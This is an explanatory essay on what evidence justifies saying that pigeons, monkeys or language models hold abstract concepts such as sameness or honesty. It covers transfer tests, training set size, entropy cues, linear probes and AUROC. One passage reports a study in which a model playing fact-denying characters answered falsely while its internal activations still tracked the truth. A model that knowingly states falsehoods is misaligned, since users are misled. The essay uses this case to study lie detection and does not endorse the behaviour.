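# Evidential standards for claiming that an AI system holds an abstract concept such as honesty, harm or user intent

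## What it means to say that an animal or a model has a concept

An abstract concept groups things by a relation or a role rather than by a shared physical feature. Sameness is the usual example. Two apples are the same as each other, and so are two keys, although an apple looks nothing like a key. Comparative psychologists have spent decades working out what would show that an animal has grasped such a concept. AI researchers now claim that language models have concepts of honesty, harm and user intent, and companies and governments may act on those claims.

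A pigeon can learn to peck in one place when two photographs match and in another when they differ. Zentall (2023), in *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, reports that pigeons trained on many photographs also choose correctly with new ones. *Social Priors* (2026) reports something comparable for a language model. A simple formula, applied to the numbers the model computes while processing a statement, ranks true statements above false ones with few mistakes. The pigeon may have the concept of sameness, and the model the concept of truth, but these results do not establish that. A subject can pass a test built around sameness without using sameness, a point that Hochmann, Carey and Mehler (2018), in *Infants learn a rule predicated on the relation same*, call "obvious upon reflection, but easy to lose sight of".

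A test can credit an animal or a language model with an ability it lacks, or miss one it has. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, give AI researchers an example of each mistake from animal psychology. In the 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to solve arithmetic problems, until it emerged that his owner was unconsciously giving him cues to the answers. In another case, early experimenters put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen and left the reward there. Dogs searched badly, and the experimenters concluded that dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects. In fact, the container had distracted the dogs, which were tracking it instead of the reward.

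### Three kinds of concept

Psychologists have never agreed on a definition of "concept", as Zentall, Wasserman and Urcuioli (2014) acknowledge in *Associative Concept Learning in Animals*, but they usefully divide concepts into three kinds. Perceptual concepts group things that look alike, such as trees or chairs. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*, a review that applies the same division to neural networks, reports that pigeons can learn to sort pictures with people in them from pictures without, and can then sort unfamiliar pictures. Stimulus generalization, in which a subject responds to a new item because it resembles a trained one, is enough to explain this.

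Associative concepts group things that are linked by a shared name, response or outcome, whether or not they look alike. The word "dog" and the animal are an example. Pigeons form such groups too. In one experiment that Zentall describes, they learned to peck a large circle after either a red light or a vertical line, and a small circle after either a green light or a horizontal line. Then they learned to peck blue after the red light. When shown the vertical line, they tended to choose blue as well, without having been trained on that combination.

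Abstract concepts, which Zentall and colleagues call relational, are based on relations between things, while perceptual categories are based on shared features. A relation such as sameness is not tied to particular items, so it applies to an almost unlimited range of them, as *Same/Different Abstract Concept Learning by Archerfish (Toxotes chatareus)* points out.

Sameness became the standard case for reasons that Hochmann and colleagues trace back at least to work by the psychologist David Premack in 1983. No perceptual feature captures the content of "same" the way one captures the content of "green". Sameness is also central to analogy, and its negation is another concept, difference, so experimenters can ask whether a subject builds one concept out of the other. Sameness is also practical to test because experimenters can make identical pairs out of anything. A subject that has only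 learned to peck at red things gets no help from that when the next pair is two green keys. Nobody disputes the right answer in these tests, whereas people do dispute what counts as honest.

Honesty, harm and intent are abstract in the same sense. An engineer who says a bridge is safe after finding a dangerous crack in it is lying, though a colleague who had inspected the bridge and believed it was safe could say the same words honestly. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) quotes a definition on which an AI lies if it states something it believes to be false. Lying in this sense is a relation between a statement and a belief, so inspecting the statement alone will not reveal it. Harm is a relation between an event and someone's interests, and a user's intent is the purpose of a request, which the wording may not make clear.

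A language model could still sort many such cases by association. Zentall and colleagues repeat an example from the psychologists Miller and Dollard, in which a tribe's enemies share no physical mark. A tribesman who has learned to call each of them "enemy" can respond to all of them as he learned to respond to one. A model trained on text in which "poison" and "explosive" often appear near warnings could form a similar class. That class would look very much like a concept of harm until the model was tested on a harmful request that used none of the usual vocabulary.

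### Two tasks for testing sameness

In a same/different task, the subject gives one response when the items are identical and another when they are not. Zentall describes the version that Katz and Wright used with pigeons. The pigeon sees a colour photograph, say of an apple, and pecks it. A second photograph then appears, with a white square to the side. If the second photograph matches the first, the pigeon is rewarded for pecking it. If it shows something else, such as a duck, the pigeon must peck the white square.

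In matching-to-sample, the subject sees a sample and must choose the item identical to it. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* (Zentall, 2021) describes the usual apparatus, a box with three pecking keys. The middle key turns red. The side keys then light up, one red and one green, and a peck at the red one brings grain. On another trial the middle key turns green, and the green side key is correct.

A pigeon that gets all these trials right may have learned one rule, "choose whatever matches", or two, "after red, peck red" and "after green, peck green". The behaviourist B. F. Skinner held that pigeons learn only chains from sample to response to reward, in which sameness plays no part. Scores on red and green cannot distinguish the two accounts, because both predict the same pecks. Testing the pigeon on blue and yellow might, since only a pigeon with the general rule can apply it to them at once.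 Researchers therefore rely on transfer tests, which use items the subject never met in training and have demanding criteria of their own. In a harder task, relational matching-to-sample, the subject must match one pair to another, such as AA to BB rather than CD. *Sameness Versus Difference From Physical Similarity to Analogy* explains the extra difficulty by noting that one can mentally lay A over A, but not AA over BB.

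### Reading a language model with a probe

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is. Tokens are strings of characters that often occur together; as Voudouris and colleagues explain, a common number such as 100 may be a single token. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes them using the surrounding text. It uses the final lists to compute probabilities for the next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training sets the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how each layer does its calculations. Activations are the results of those calculations for a particular input.

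A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off those activations. To build one for truth, they collect statements with known answers, run each through the model, record the activations at a chosen layer and token, and fit a formula that gives high scores to the true statements and low scores to the false. The probe is no part of the model, which runs the same way without it. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, writes the score of a linear probe as

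s(h) = wᵀz(h) + b

Here h is the list of activations, and z(h) is the same list rescaled so that each entry measures how far that activation is from its average in the training data. The list w holds one weight per entry, and b is a constant. The term wᵀz(h) is the sum of the entries of z(h), each multiplied by its weight. With three activations instead of the thousands in a real model, z(h) might be (1.2, −0.5, 0.3), w might be (0.8, −1.0, 0.5) and b might be −0.2. The score is then 0.96 + 0.50 + 0.15 − 0.20 = 1.41.

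Geometrically, each list of activations is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. The weights w define a line through that space, called a direction, and the score measures how far along the line the point lies. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that Marks and Tegmark showed in 2024 that large language models represent truth as an approximately linear direction, but adds that doubts remain about what the probes measure. The broader idea that concepts correspond to lines or flat regions in activation space is called the linear representation hypothesis.

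To report how well a score separates two groups, researchers mostly use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Despite the name, one can compute it by counting. Suppose a truth probe gives five statements these scores:

| Statement | True or false | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | 2.1 |
| Madrid is in Spain | true | 1.4 |
| Oslo is in Peru | false | 0.9 |
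| Cairo is in Egypt | true | 0.3 |
| Lima is in Japan | false | −1.0 |

Three true statements and two false ones make six pairs of one true and one false. The true statement has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. In the remaining pair, the true statement about Cairo scores lower than the false one about Oslo. A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, a random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a ranking that puts every false statement above every true one gives 0. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

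The direction in *Social Priors* came from layer 49 of one model, Qwen3-32B, at the last token of each statement. On 200 new statements in each of 15 models, it reached an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00, with a median of 0.96. Those scores are strong, but at a threshold that held false positives to 1 percent, the direction caught only half of the positive cases in the median model. At 5 percent, it caught about three quarters.

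### Four claims behind one phrase

Someone who says that a system "has the concept of honesty" may mean that it responds differently to honest and dishonest instances, that it represents honesty, that it uses that representation, or that it values honesty. People easily shift from one meaning to another because the phrase fits all four.

Tests observe differences in response, such as when the pigeon pecks differently at matching and non-matching pairs, or a chatbot refuses one request and grants another. Strictly speaking, a probe's AUROC also measures a difference in response, because it shows that the model's internal activations differ between the true and false statements in the test set. Very different mechanisms can produce exactly the same behaviour, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* counts among the major difficulties of the field.

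Saying that a system represents a concept means that some internal state varies with the concept itself, and not with something that merely accompanies it. Klein gives a proof that AUROC cannot establish this. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 otherwise, and let N be the same for praise of the food. Score A is T, and score B is T + 0.5N. Reviews that praise the service get 1 from score A and either 1 or 1.5 from score B; all other reviews get 0 from score A and either 0 or 0.5 from score B. Both scores rank every review that praises the service above every review that does not, so both have an AUROC of 1. But editing a review to change only whether it praises the food changes score B and not score A.

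The problem is subtler with animals. Hochmann and colleagues describe a procedure that would solve matching-to-sample with any item: remember the sample, and choose it when it appears again. A subject that follows this procedure is sensitive to sameness, but it has no internal symbol for "same" that it could use in another rule.

Another question is whether the model uses the pattern a probe finds. Anyone can tell a tree's age from its rings, though nothing in the tree depends on the count. Likewise, a probe may detect a pattern that plays no part in what the model writes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) makes this point in general terms and describes one remedy from Elazar and colleagues, which is to find the direction with a probe, remove it from the activations, and measure how much the model's performance changes. Some would refuse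 to call an unused pattern a representation at all. Either way, showing that the model uses a pattern takes a different experiment from showing that the pattern exists.

Having a concept does not imply valuing it. The pigeon pecks for grain, and nobody supposes that it cares about sameness. Similarly, a competent liar has to keep track of the truth. Von Klinski and colleagues had the model Llama 3.3 70B play flat-earthers, phrenologists and other characters who deny plain facts. They then put those false answers, together with true ones, under the same character's instructions, and their own probe still ranked the true answers above the false ones with an AUROC of 0.976. The activations distinguished true from false even where the model had answered falsely. Evidence that a system values honesty has to come from its choices when honesty conflicts with something else, rather than from a probe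 score.

Mistakes about these distinctions can cause financial loss or worse when a developer or regulator relies on the claim. Lin (2025) argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* that more ambitious claims need more evidence. A tool that classifies text may need only accuracy and reliability, while a claim that a model simulates anxiety also needs experimental controls and evidence that the measure captures anxiety. Klein warns that scores used in auditing can pick up attributes such as gender or religion and still pass every accuracy check. In animal welfare, where research informs law, the philosopher Jonathan Birch has proposed that scientists set their standards of evidence by the moral consequences of being wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his proposal and the disputes over how strict the standards should be. By that reasoning, a regulator could accept a truth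 probe as one of several checks on fairly modest evidence, because the others may catch what it misses. A developer who wants to drop the other checks because the model "understands harm" is also claiming use and value, and needs evidence for both.

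## Testing transfer to new cases

A transfer test should distinguish a pigeon that chooses whatever matches the sample from one that has only learned which item to peck after each sample, but psychologists took decades to learn how to run such tests properly. From the 1960s to the early 1980s, pigeons repeatedly failed them, and some researchers concluded that pigeons could not learn the matching concept. Later experiments showed that the training had caused these failures. Other pigeons passed tests that were too easy because the "new" items looked to them much like the old ones.

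### Three criteria for a transfer test

The psychologists Jeffrey Katz, Anthony Wright and their colleagues judge a transfer test by three criteria. The test items must be new to the animal and unlike the trained items, no test item may appear twice, and the animal must do as well on new items as on trained ones, which is the standard for full transfer. Katz and Wright (2020) again listed novel items and full transfer among the criteria, and concluded that all six species they discussed had achieved full transfer.

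Items must be new because an animal has a history of reward with anything it has met before, and that history may be enough to tell it where to peck. They must also look different, to rule out stimulus generalization. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, give the example of an animal that trains with a circle and a vertical line. Success with an oval and a tilted line would prove little. Red and green would make a better test, since colours have nothing in common with shapes. (With a language model, the difficulty starts earlier, since its training text may already contain the test item.)

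Test trials should also not mix new items with trained ones. Suppose the sample and the correct choice are both new, and the wrong choice is a familiar duck. An animal that has learned that the duck goes with a duck sample can reject it and choose the only other option, without noticing that this option matches the sample.

The rule against repetition exists because animals keep learning during the test. If a new picture appears ten times and each correct peck brings food, the animal has been trained on that picture by the end. Experimenters who have too few suitable items to avoid repetition can report the first trial with each item separately, or show that accuracy did not change over the repetitions.

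Some researchers instead measure how quickly an animal learns the task with new items, but this leaves more to judgement. Colombo and Scarf imagine an animal that needed 500 trials to learn matching with its first items and 50 with the next. They suggest that most people would credit it with the concept, but it is less clear whether they would if it had needed 100. This problem did not arise in one experiment, where infant chimpanzees took 816 trials to reach about 85 percent correct and then stayed at that level over their first 24 trials with new items.

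The third criterion compares accuracy on new items with the baseline, which is accuracy on trained items. Suppose an animal's baseline is 90 percent and it scores 70 percent on new items, in a task where guessing gives 50 percent. It may have the concept but apply it on only half of the new trials, guessing on the rest:

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

Alternatively, it may have no concept and rely on stimulus generalization on every trial. On trained items it beats chance by 40 percentage points. If the new items resemble the trained ones closely enough for half of that advantage to carry over, its score is

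50% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%

The two explanations fit the score equally well but predict different results on individual items. Stimulus generalization should produce higher accuracy on the new items that look most like trained ones, whereas applying a concept on a random half of the trials should not.

If the score on new items is 90 percent, the second explanation is harder to defend, because the whole advantage would have to carry over to those items. That is hard to believe if they look nothing like the old ones. Full transfer is therefore convincing only when the test also meets the first criterion.

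An animal that has the concept may still fall short of full transfer, because it may also have memorised answers to the trained items, which raises its baseline but not its score on new ones. An animal whose true accuracy is 80 percent can score 10 points higher or lower than that by chance on a 60-trial test. A small test may therefore miss a real gap between new and trained items, so "no significant difference from baseline" is stronger evidence of full transfer when it rests on many trials.

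### How many examples an animal needs

Many of the pigeons that failed early transfer tests had trained with only two or three items. Katz, Wright and their colleagues suspected that this was too few, so they varied the number of training pictures in their experiments. *Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning* (Wright and Kelly, 2017) summarises the results for several species.

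The animals did Katz and Wright's same/different task, with photographs and a white square. The experimenters showed only two pictures at a time because an animal can sort larger arrays by how varied they look. Training began with eight pictures, which make 64 pairs, 8 identical and 56 different. Half of the trials in each session showed identical pairs.

Once an animal had learned the task, it took a transfer test over six sessions. Each session had 90 trials using trained pictures mixed with 10 using new ones, and each new picture appeared in only one trial. The experimenters then repeatedly doubled the training set, from 8 pictures up to 128 for monkeys and 1,024 for pigeons. They retrained the animal after each doubling and tested transfer at every size except 16.

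After training on eight pictures, the monkeys and pigeons were at chance with new ones. Their transfer improved as the set grew, until they did as well on new pictures as on trained ones, at about 80 to 85 percent correct. Wright and Kelly report that two members of the crow family did better at the start:

| Species | Accuracy on new pictures after training on 8 | Set size at full transfer |
|---|---|---|
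| Rhesus and capuchin monkeys | 50% (chance) | 128 |
| Pigeons | 50% (chance) | 256 |
| Clark's nutcrackers | 66% | 128 |
| Black-billed magpies | above chance | 128 |

An experimenter who stopped at eight pictures would have concluded that pigeons and monkeys lack the concept and that nutcrackers have part of it. *Same/different concept learning by primates and birds*, an overview of these experiments, concludes that they contradict the long-accepted view that nonhuman animals cannot learn the concept.

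The pigeons that reached full transfer had by then trained far longer than they had before their first test, so practice alone might explain their improvement. To check, Katz and Wright kept a control group on the original eight pictures. These birds trained for as long as the others and took the same transfer tests at the same points, but they never transferred. Extra practice and exposure to the 420 new pairs in the tests were therefore not enough to produce transfer.

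Another group also trained on eight pictures but took only one test, at the end, to separate the effects of training from those of earlier tests. If the first control group had begun to transfer, comparing the two groups would have shown whether the tests had taught it to. The birds in this group also failed to transfer, so repeated testing is unlikely to have held the first group back.

The evidence from monkeys is weaker because the control condition had only one rhesus monkey. The monkey improved on its second and third tests, then fell back to chance on the fourth. Nobody knows why, though long training on a few pictures may interfere with learning the relation.

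Results from pigeons that began with more pictures support the same conclusion. In *Concept Learning Carryover Effects From the Initial Training Set in Pigeons*, Nakamura, Wright and colleagues started three groups on 32, 64 or 1,024 pictures. The group that started on 32 learned the task as fast as earlier pigeons had with eight, and transferred better than those earlier pigeons did when they reached 32. Both groups had the same number of pictures at that point, so the difference must come from their training histories.

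In *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2015), each doubling of the training set raised the birds' transfer performance by about the same number of percentage points. A curve of transfer against set size is more informative than a single pass or fail, because it shows how performance depends on training and lets researchers compare species at many set sizes.

Wright and Kelly's group chose nutcrackers because they thought that storing thousands of pine seeds and finding them again months later might favour relational learning. Magpies depend much less on stored food, yet they performed almost identically, so both species seem to have the advantage regardless of feeding habits. The comparison between pigeons and monkeys is harder to interpret because the procedures differed. Pigeons had to peck the first picture 20 times before they could answer, rhesus monkeys had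 to touch it 10 times, and capuchins did not have to touch it. This requirement affects learning, because rhesus monkeys that made the 10 touches needed fewer pictures to transfer well than one that made none.

Animals do not always need hundreds of examples. Wright and Kelly also discuss an experiment by Martinho and Kacelnik, who exposed newly hatched ducklings for 25 minutes to a single moving pair of objects, either identical or different. Half an hour later, the ducklings preferred to follow new pairs that showed the relation they had seen. The experiment meets the requirement of new items, but it measures a preference, so it provides no baseline accuracy for judging full transfer.

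### What pigeons learn when they fail to transfer

An earlier experiment by Wright and colleagues, described in Wright's *Learning Strategies in Matching to Sample*, showed the effect of a large training set on matching-to-sample. One group of pigeons trained with two cartoons, a duck and an apple, and another trained with 152 cartoons, each shown once a day. Both groups learned to match, the two-cartoon group in 25 sessions on average and the 152-cartoon group in 360. With new cartoons, the 152-cartoon group scored 80 percent, the same as its baseline, while the two-cartoon group scored close to chance.

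The pigeons trained on two cartoons had clearly learned something, since they matched those cartoons well. The accepted explanation, from Skinner, was that they had learned a separate if-then rule for each sample, such as "if duck, choose duck", which is useless with a new cartoon. But they might instead have memorised each complete display, for example "when I see duck, duck, apple in a row, peck left", which would also fail with new cartoons.

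Wright found a way to separate the two possibilities by using three cartoons: a duck, an apple and a bunch of grapes. Three cartoons make 12 displays, because there are three possible samples, two possible wrong choices for each, and two positions for the correct one. He trained pigeons on six displays and held back the other six. In each half, every cartoon was the sample twice, the correct choice once on each side, and the wrong choice once on each side. The following split meets those conditions, with the sample in the middle of each display:

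| Sample | Trained displays | Held-back displays |
|---|---|---|
| Duck | duck–duck–apple, grapes–duck–duck | duck–duck–grapes, apple–duck–duck |
| Apple | apple–apple–grapes, duck–apple–apple | apple–apple–duck, grapes–apple–apple |
| Grapes | grapes–grapes–duck, apple–grapes–grapes | grapes–grapes–apple, duck–grapes–grapes |

A pigeon with the rule "if duck, choose duck" should do as well on the held-back displays as on the trained ones. A pigeon that has memorised whole displays should not, since it has never seen these arrangements. Wright then tested the same birds with new cartoons, each of which he showed only once. Each way of learning predicts a different pattern:

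| What the pigeon learned | Trained displays | Held-back displays | New cartoons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each display as a whole | high | chance | chance |
| An if-then rule for each sample | high | high | chance |
| To choose whatever matches | high | high | high |

Another advantage of the test with held-back displays is that all its cartoons are familiar, so a pigeon has no reason to shy away from them.

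Wright expected to find if-then rules, but his first pigeons, which had to peck the sample once before the choices appeared, scored at chance on the held-back displays. They had apparently memorised the training displays. His 1997 paper, *Concept Learning and Learning Strategies*, compares groups of four pigeons that had to peck the sample 0, 1, 10 or 20 times. The 0-peck and 1-peck groups showed little or no transfer to either kind of test. The 10-peck group scored 66 percent on new cartoons, against a baseline of 78 percent. The 20-peck group showed full transfer after training on only three cartoons.

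The group with 10 pecks averaged 66 percent, a real case of the ambiguous middle score. The four birds scored 60, 66, 68 and 70 percent, so each had transferred in part. The same average could have come from two birds that had the concept and two that did not. Wright concludes that the birds had learned something about matching and had also memorised displays from training, which helped them only with those displays.

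The effect of the pecks makes sense, because a pigeon that sees all three pictures at once has no particular reason to treat the middle one as a sample. If it must peck a picture of a duck 20 times before the other two appear, it is more likely to notice the duck as a separate thing, and then to notice that one of the choices is also a duck. More pecking does not always help, since two pigeons that had to peck 40 times scored only 70 and 66 percent on new cartoons. Wright suggests that pecking may have replaced the sample in guiding their behaviour, or that they had not trained for long enough.

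The case for memorised displays rests partly on elimination, since chance scores on both tests rule out if-then rules and the concept. Wright also gives some direct evidence. When he turned the duck upside down in otherwise familiar displays, the birds that had apparently memorised the displays fell to chance. The birds that had learned to match after 20 pecks had no trouble, because the upside-down ducks still matched each other.

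Pigeons sometimes do learn if-then rules. When experimenters used the split design again in 2008, their pigeons transferred to held-back displays but not to new cartoons, as expected if they had learned if-then rules. They also seemed to have partly memorised whole displays. Whether the birds pecked the sample once or 20 times made no systematic difference in that experiment. The number of cartoons also matters. Colombo and Scarf describe pigeons that made 20 pecks and still failed to transfer after training with two cartoons or shapes, while others succeeded after training with three. Two items make only four displays, which are much easier to memorise than the 12 that three items make. So 20 pecks can help a pigeon learn the concept but do not guarantee it.

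Success can also depend on which new items the experimenter picks. In experiments that Colombo and Scarf compare, monkeys and pigeons transferred readily when the new items were a colour and a shape, but both species failed when they were two shapes. Researchers who base a claim on one kind of new item should therefore say which kind they used.

### How new items can mislead

The newness of a stimulus can itself affect an animal's choices. In 1961, Cumming and Berryman trained pigeons to match red, green and blue, and then replaced every blue light with a yellow one. When the sample was red or green and yellow was the wrong choice, the pigeons did as well as before. When yellow was both the sample and the correct choice, their accuracy fell to chance. This looked like good evidence for Skinner's view, since the birds seemed to have rules for red and green but none for yellow.

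*Pigeons learn two matching tasks, two nonmatching tasks, or one of each* (Zentall, Peng and Mueller, 2022) explains that the test was flawed because every yellow trial made the pigeon choose between yellow and a familiar colour. Pigeons tend to avoid unfamiliar things, and a bird that avoided yellow would be right when the sample was red or green and wrong when it was yellow. Avoidance alone should have put the birds below chance on yellow samples, but they scored at chance. The paper suggests that the birds may have been drawn to yellow because it matched the sample, but put off because it was new.

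In 1974, Zentall and Hogan removed this bias by making both choices new. They trained some pigeons to match red and green, and others to choose the colour that did not match. They then moved all the birds to yellow and blue. Half kept the same task, and half switched to the other. The birds that kept their task did better with the new colours, as one would expect if they had learned a general rule.

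The colours were not new enough. Colombo and Scarf point out that pigeons tend to code yellow as similar to red, and blue as similar to green. A bird that has learned "after red, peck red" therefore already has some tendency to peck yellow after yellow. This tendency helps if the bird keeps matching, but the bird has to unlearn it when switched to nonmatching. Stimulus generalization could thus explain the result that seemed to show a concept. Human experimenters may easily miss this because yellow and red look quite different to them.

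Zentall and Hogan tried again in 1976, training pigeons with a circle and a plus sign and testing them with red and green. The birds that kept their task again learned faster than those that switched, but by a smaller margin. Colombo and Scarf remain doubtful because pigeons learn to match red and green quickly anyway. That is a good reason not to read much into fast learning by one group, but it has less force against the comparison between groups, since the birds that switched tasks had the same easy colours. Wilson, Mackintosh and Boakes raised a more serious challenge. Wright reports that they traced this kind of advantage to factors other than the concept.

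Using more training pictures does not remove the problem of similarity and can make it worse. Zentall and colleagues observe that a large set makes it unlikely that an animal will memorise the answer to each pair, but more likely that part of a new picture will resemble part of an old one. For example, a test photograph may contain a flower, or just a patch of colour, like one seen in training. This objection applies to the experiments with 128 and 256 pictures.

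Similarity could explain those results only in a fairly complicated way. The animals could not get the answer just from a new flower's resemblance to a trained flower, because even in the set of eight, each picture appeared in both identical and different pairs. The new pair as a whole would have to resemble a trained pair. Katz and Wright also asked people to rate how similar the test pictures were to the trained ones, and found little or no correlation between those ratings and the animals' accuracy. This evidence helps, but it assumes that pigeons and monkeys see similarity roughly as people do, and the same assumption was the mistake with yellow and red.

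Tests can also use familiar items in new combinations instead of new items. Zentall describes such an experiment with pigeons and four colours. In training, each sample colour appeared with two choices, the matching colour and one other colour that was always the same for that sample. With a red sample, for example, the choices might be red and green. Some pigeons had to choose the match (red) and others the nonmatch (green). On test trials, the experimenters replaced either the red or the green choice with blue, which the birds knew well but had never seen with a red sample.

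The matching group behaved as Skinner would have predicted. When green was replaced, the birds still chose red most of the time. When red was replaced, they fell to chance between green and blue. But on Skinner's account, the nonmatching group should have learned "after red, peck green" and done badly when green was replaced. Instead, these birds did well as long as red was there to avoid. When red was replaced, they fell to chance, even though green, which had always brought them food on red trials, was still available.

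Both groups were therefore using the colour that matched the sample, one to choose it and the other to avoid it. Fear of novelty cannot explain this, because every colour was familiar. But the experiment does not establish that the pigeons learned a general rule, because a pigeon with four separate habits, such as "after red, avoid red", would behave in the same way. Those habits alone do not explain why both groups relied on the matching colour when either colour would have served. The result is good evidence that sameness matters to pigeons, but it cannot show whether they would respond to sameness among items they had never seen.

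The finding has also proved hard to reproduce with other procedures. Zentall, Peng and Mueller trained pigeons on two pairs of colours at once, red with green and yellow with blue. Some birds had to choose the matching colour with both pairs, some had to choose the nonmatching colour with both, and some had one task of each type. On test trials, a colour from the other pair replaced one of the choices. Accuracy fell from about 90 percent to about 70 percent whichever choice was replaced, so neither the matching nor the nonmatching colour fully controlled what the birds did. In training, the birds with two tasks of the same type learned no faster than the birds with one of each. If the pigeons had been learning a general rule from the start, learning one matching task should have helped them learn another, and learning a matching task alongside a nonmatching task should have made both harder.

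## Explaining success without the concept

Testing with new items rules out memorised displays and if-then rules, but not a cue that accompanies sameness whatever the items are. An animal that relies on such a cue can transfer to new pictures as well as an animal that has the concept. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs trials on which the cue and the concept lead to different answers. Psychologists have sometimes discovered which trials to use only after an animal made a mistake that few people would make.

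### Variety in place of sameness

Pigeons find it hard to judge whether two items are the same. Young and Wasserman's *Stimulus Control in Complex Visual Arrays* describes a 1983 experiment in which birds learned to peck one key for two circles or two plus signs, and another key for one of each. The birds reached 87 percent correct, but scored only 59 percent when the experimenters replaced the shapes with red and green. In 1995, Wasserman and two colleagues showed pigeons 16 computer icons at once, either 16 copies of one icon or 16 different ones. The pigeons scored 83 percent with the trained icons and 71 percent with new ones. Young and Wasserman's *Simultaneous Same-Different Discrimination* reports a later experiment in which four pigeons reached 93 percent on the trained icons after 4,800 trials, and 79 percent on new ones.

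Pigeons that passed the 16-icon test, which looked like good evidence that they had learned sameness, may instead have been judging how varied each display was. *Concept Learning in Animals* (Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues, 2008) describes how the experimenters then trained these birds with displays of 12, 8, 4 and 2 icons. When the birds saw two different icons, they repeatedly pecked "same", and within a day or two they stopped pecking at these displays. To most people, two different icons are just as different as 16. The experimenters could not explain the result until they considered that the birds might be responding to variety.

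A standard measure of variety is entropy, which comes from information theory:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the display that one kind of icon takes up. For each kind of icon, one multiplies p by its base-2 logarithm, then adds up the results and reverses the sign. The answer is in bits. Four displays show how it works:

- With 16 different icons, each has a share of 1/16, and log₂(1/16) is −4. The entropy is 16 × 1/16 × 4 = 4 bits.
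- With 16 identical icons, the only kind has a share of 1, and log₂(1) is 0. The entropy is 0.
- With two different icons, each has a share of 1/2, and log₂(1/2) is −1. The entropy is 2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1 bit.
- With eight copies each of two icons, the shares are again 1/2, so the entropy is again 1 bit.

Suppose a pigeon has learned to give one answer at 0 bits and the other at 4 bits. With any other display, it tends to give the answer that goes with the nearer value. A pigeon with a categorical rule would instead answer "different" whenever any two icons differ. The two rules agree on the training displays and disagree on the others:

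| Display | Entropy | Entropy rule | Categorical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 identical icons | 0 bits | "same" | "same" |
| 16 different icons | 4 bits | "different" | "different" |
| Two different icons | 1 bit | mostly "same" | "different" |
| Eight copies each of two icons | 1 bit | mostly "same" | "different" |

Replacing all the icons with new ones does not change the table, because the formula depends only on the shares. The original transfer test therefore could not distinguish the rules.

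The experimenters then tested smaller displays again, this time giving food for either answer so that the birds would not give up. Zentall and colleagues report these scores:

| Number of icons | Correct |
|---|---|
| 2 | 49% |
| 4 | 54% |
| 8 | 73% |
| 12 | 79% |
| 14 | 83% |
| 16 | 89% |

The birds did as well with two identical icons as with 16, and nearly all their extra errors came from calling different icons "same". Their score of 49 percent was therefore not the result of guessing, although it is close to chance. If a bird gets 90 percent of the identical displays right, for example, an overall score of 49 percent means that it got only 8 percent of the different ones right. The entropy rule predicts this pattern, since identical icons have an entropy of 0 however many there are, while the entropy of different icons falls as their number falls.

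Young, Wasserman and Garner, in *Effects of Number of Items on the Pigeon's Discrimination*, tested whether the birds were merely unused to small displays by training pigeons on displays of 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 icons from the start. These pigeons also did better with more icons, and again only when the icons differed from one another.

Young and Wasserman used mixed displays to vary entropy without changing the total number of icons. They showed pigeons two different icons eight times each, four icons four times each, or eight icons twice each, which gives entropies of 1, 2 and 3 bits. All of these displays contain icons that differ, so a pigeon following a categorical rule would choose "different" every time. The pigeons chose "different" more often as entropy increased.

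They might still have been judging the number of kinds of icon, which also rose from two to eight. In a further experiment, every mixed display therefore contained exactly four kinds, in different proportions:

| Copies of each icon | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 13, 1, 1, 1 | 0.99 bits |
| 10, 3, 2, 1 | 1.50 bits |
| 7, 5, 3, 1 | 1.75 bits |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2.00 bits |

The pigeons' answers again followed the variety of icons in the display. *An Information-Theoretic Account of Same-Different Discrimination* compares several measures of this variety across three experiments with mixed displays. Entropy accounted for 85 percent of the variation in answers between types of display, the number of kinds of icon for 70 percent, and the number of copies of the most common icon for 60 percent. These results don't show that pigeons compute entropy, because another measure that closely tracked entropy would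 fit their choices as well.

Young and Wasserman gave the task to college students without using the words "same" or "different" in the instructions. About 80 percent of the students answered "different" to nearly every mixed display, but the other 20 percent responded by degree, as the pigeons had. Zentall and colleagues suggest that the first group may have used verbal labels. They also suggest that everyone may judge variety and differ only in where they draw the line. A student who answers "different" to any display whose variety is noticeably above 0 bits will give the same answers as one who has the concept.

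Graded answers to mixed displays are therefore good evidence that a subject uses variety, but all-or-nothing answers are weaker evidence that it does not. The same difficulty affects Katz and Wright's experiments with pairs of photographs. Two identical pictures always have an entropy of 0 and two different pictures always have an entropy of 1 bit, so a pigeon that answered "different" whenever entropy exceeded half a bit would make no mistakes. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli raise this objection to same/different tasks in general in *Darwin's mistake*. Variety is a much weaker cue when only two items are shown, as the pigeons' trouble with two icons suggests, but it is still available.

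### One item that stands out

In the 1990s, Cook, Katz and Cavoto gave pigeons small grids in which either all the items were identical or one was different, such as a U among plus signs. A pigeon could tell the two kinds of grid apart by checking whether anything stood out, a cue called oddity.

When the experimenters reduced the number of items from six to four to three, accuracy fell from 81.5 to 78.3 to 74.7 percent. That makes sense if the birds were using oddity, because a U stands out more among five plus signs than among two. If they were using entropy, the smaller displays should have been easier to tell from displays of identical items, which have an entropy of 0 bits. Entropy rises from 0.65 bits for one U and five plus signs to 0.81 for one U and three plus signs and 0.92 for one U and two plus signs.

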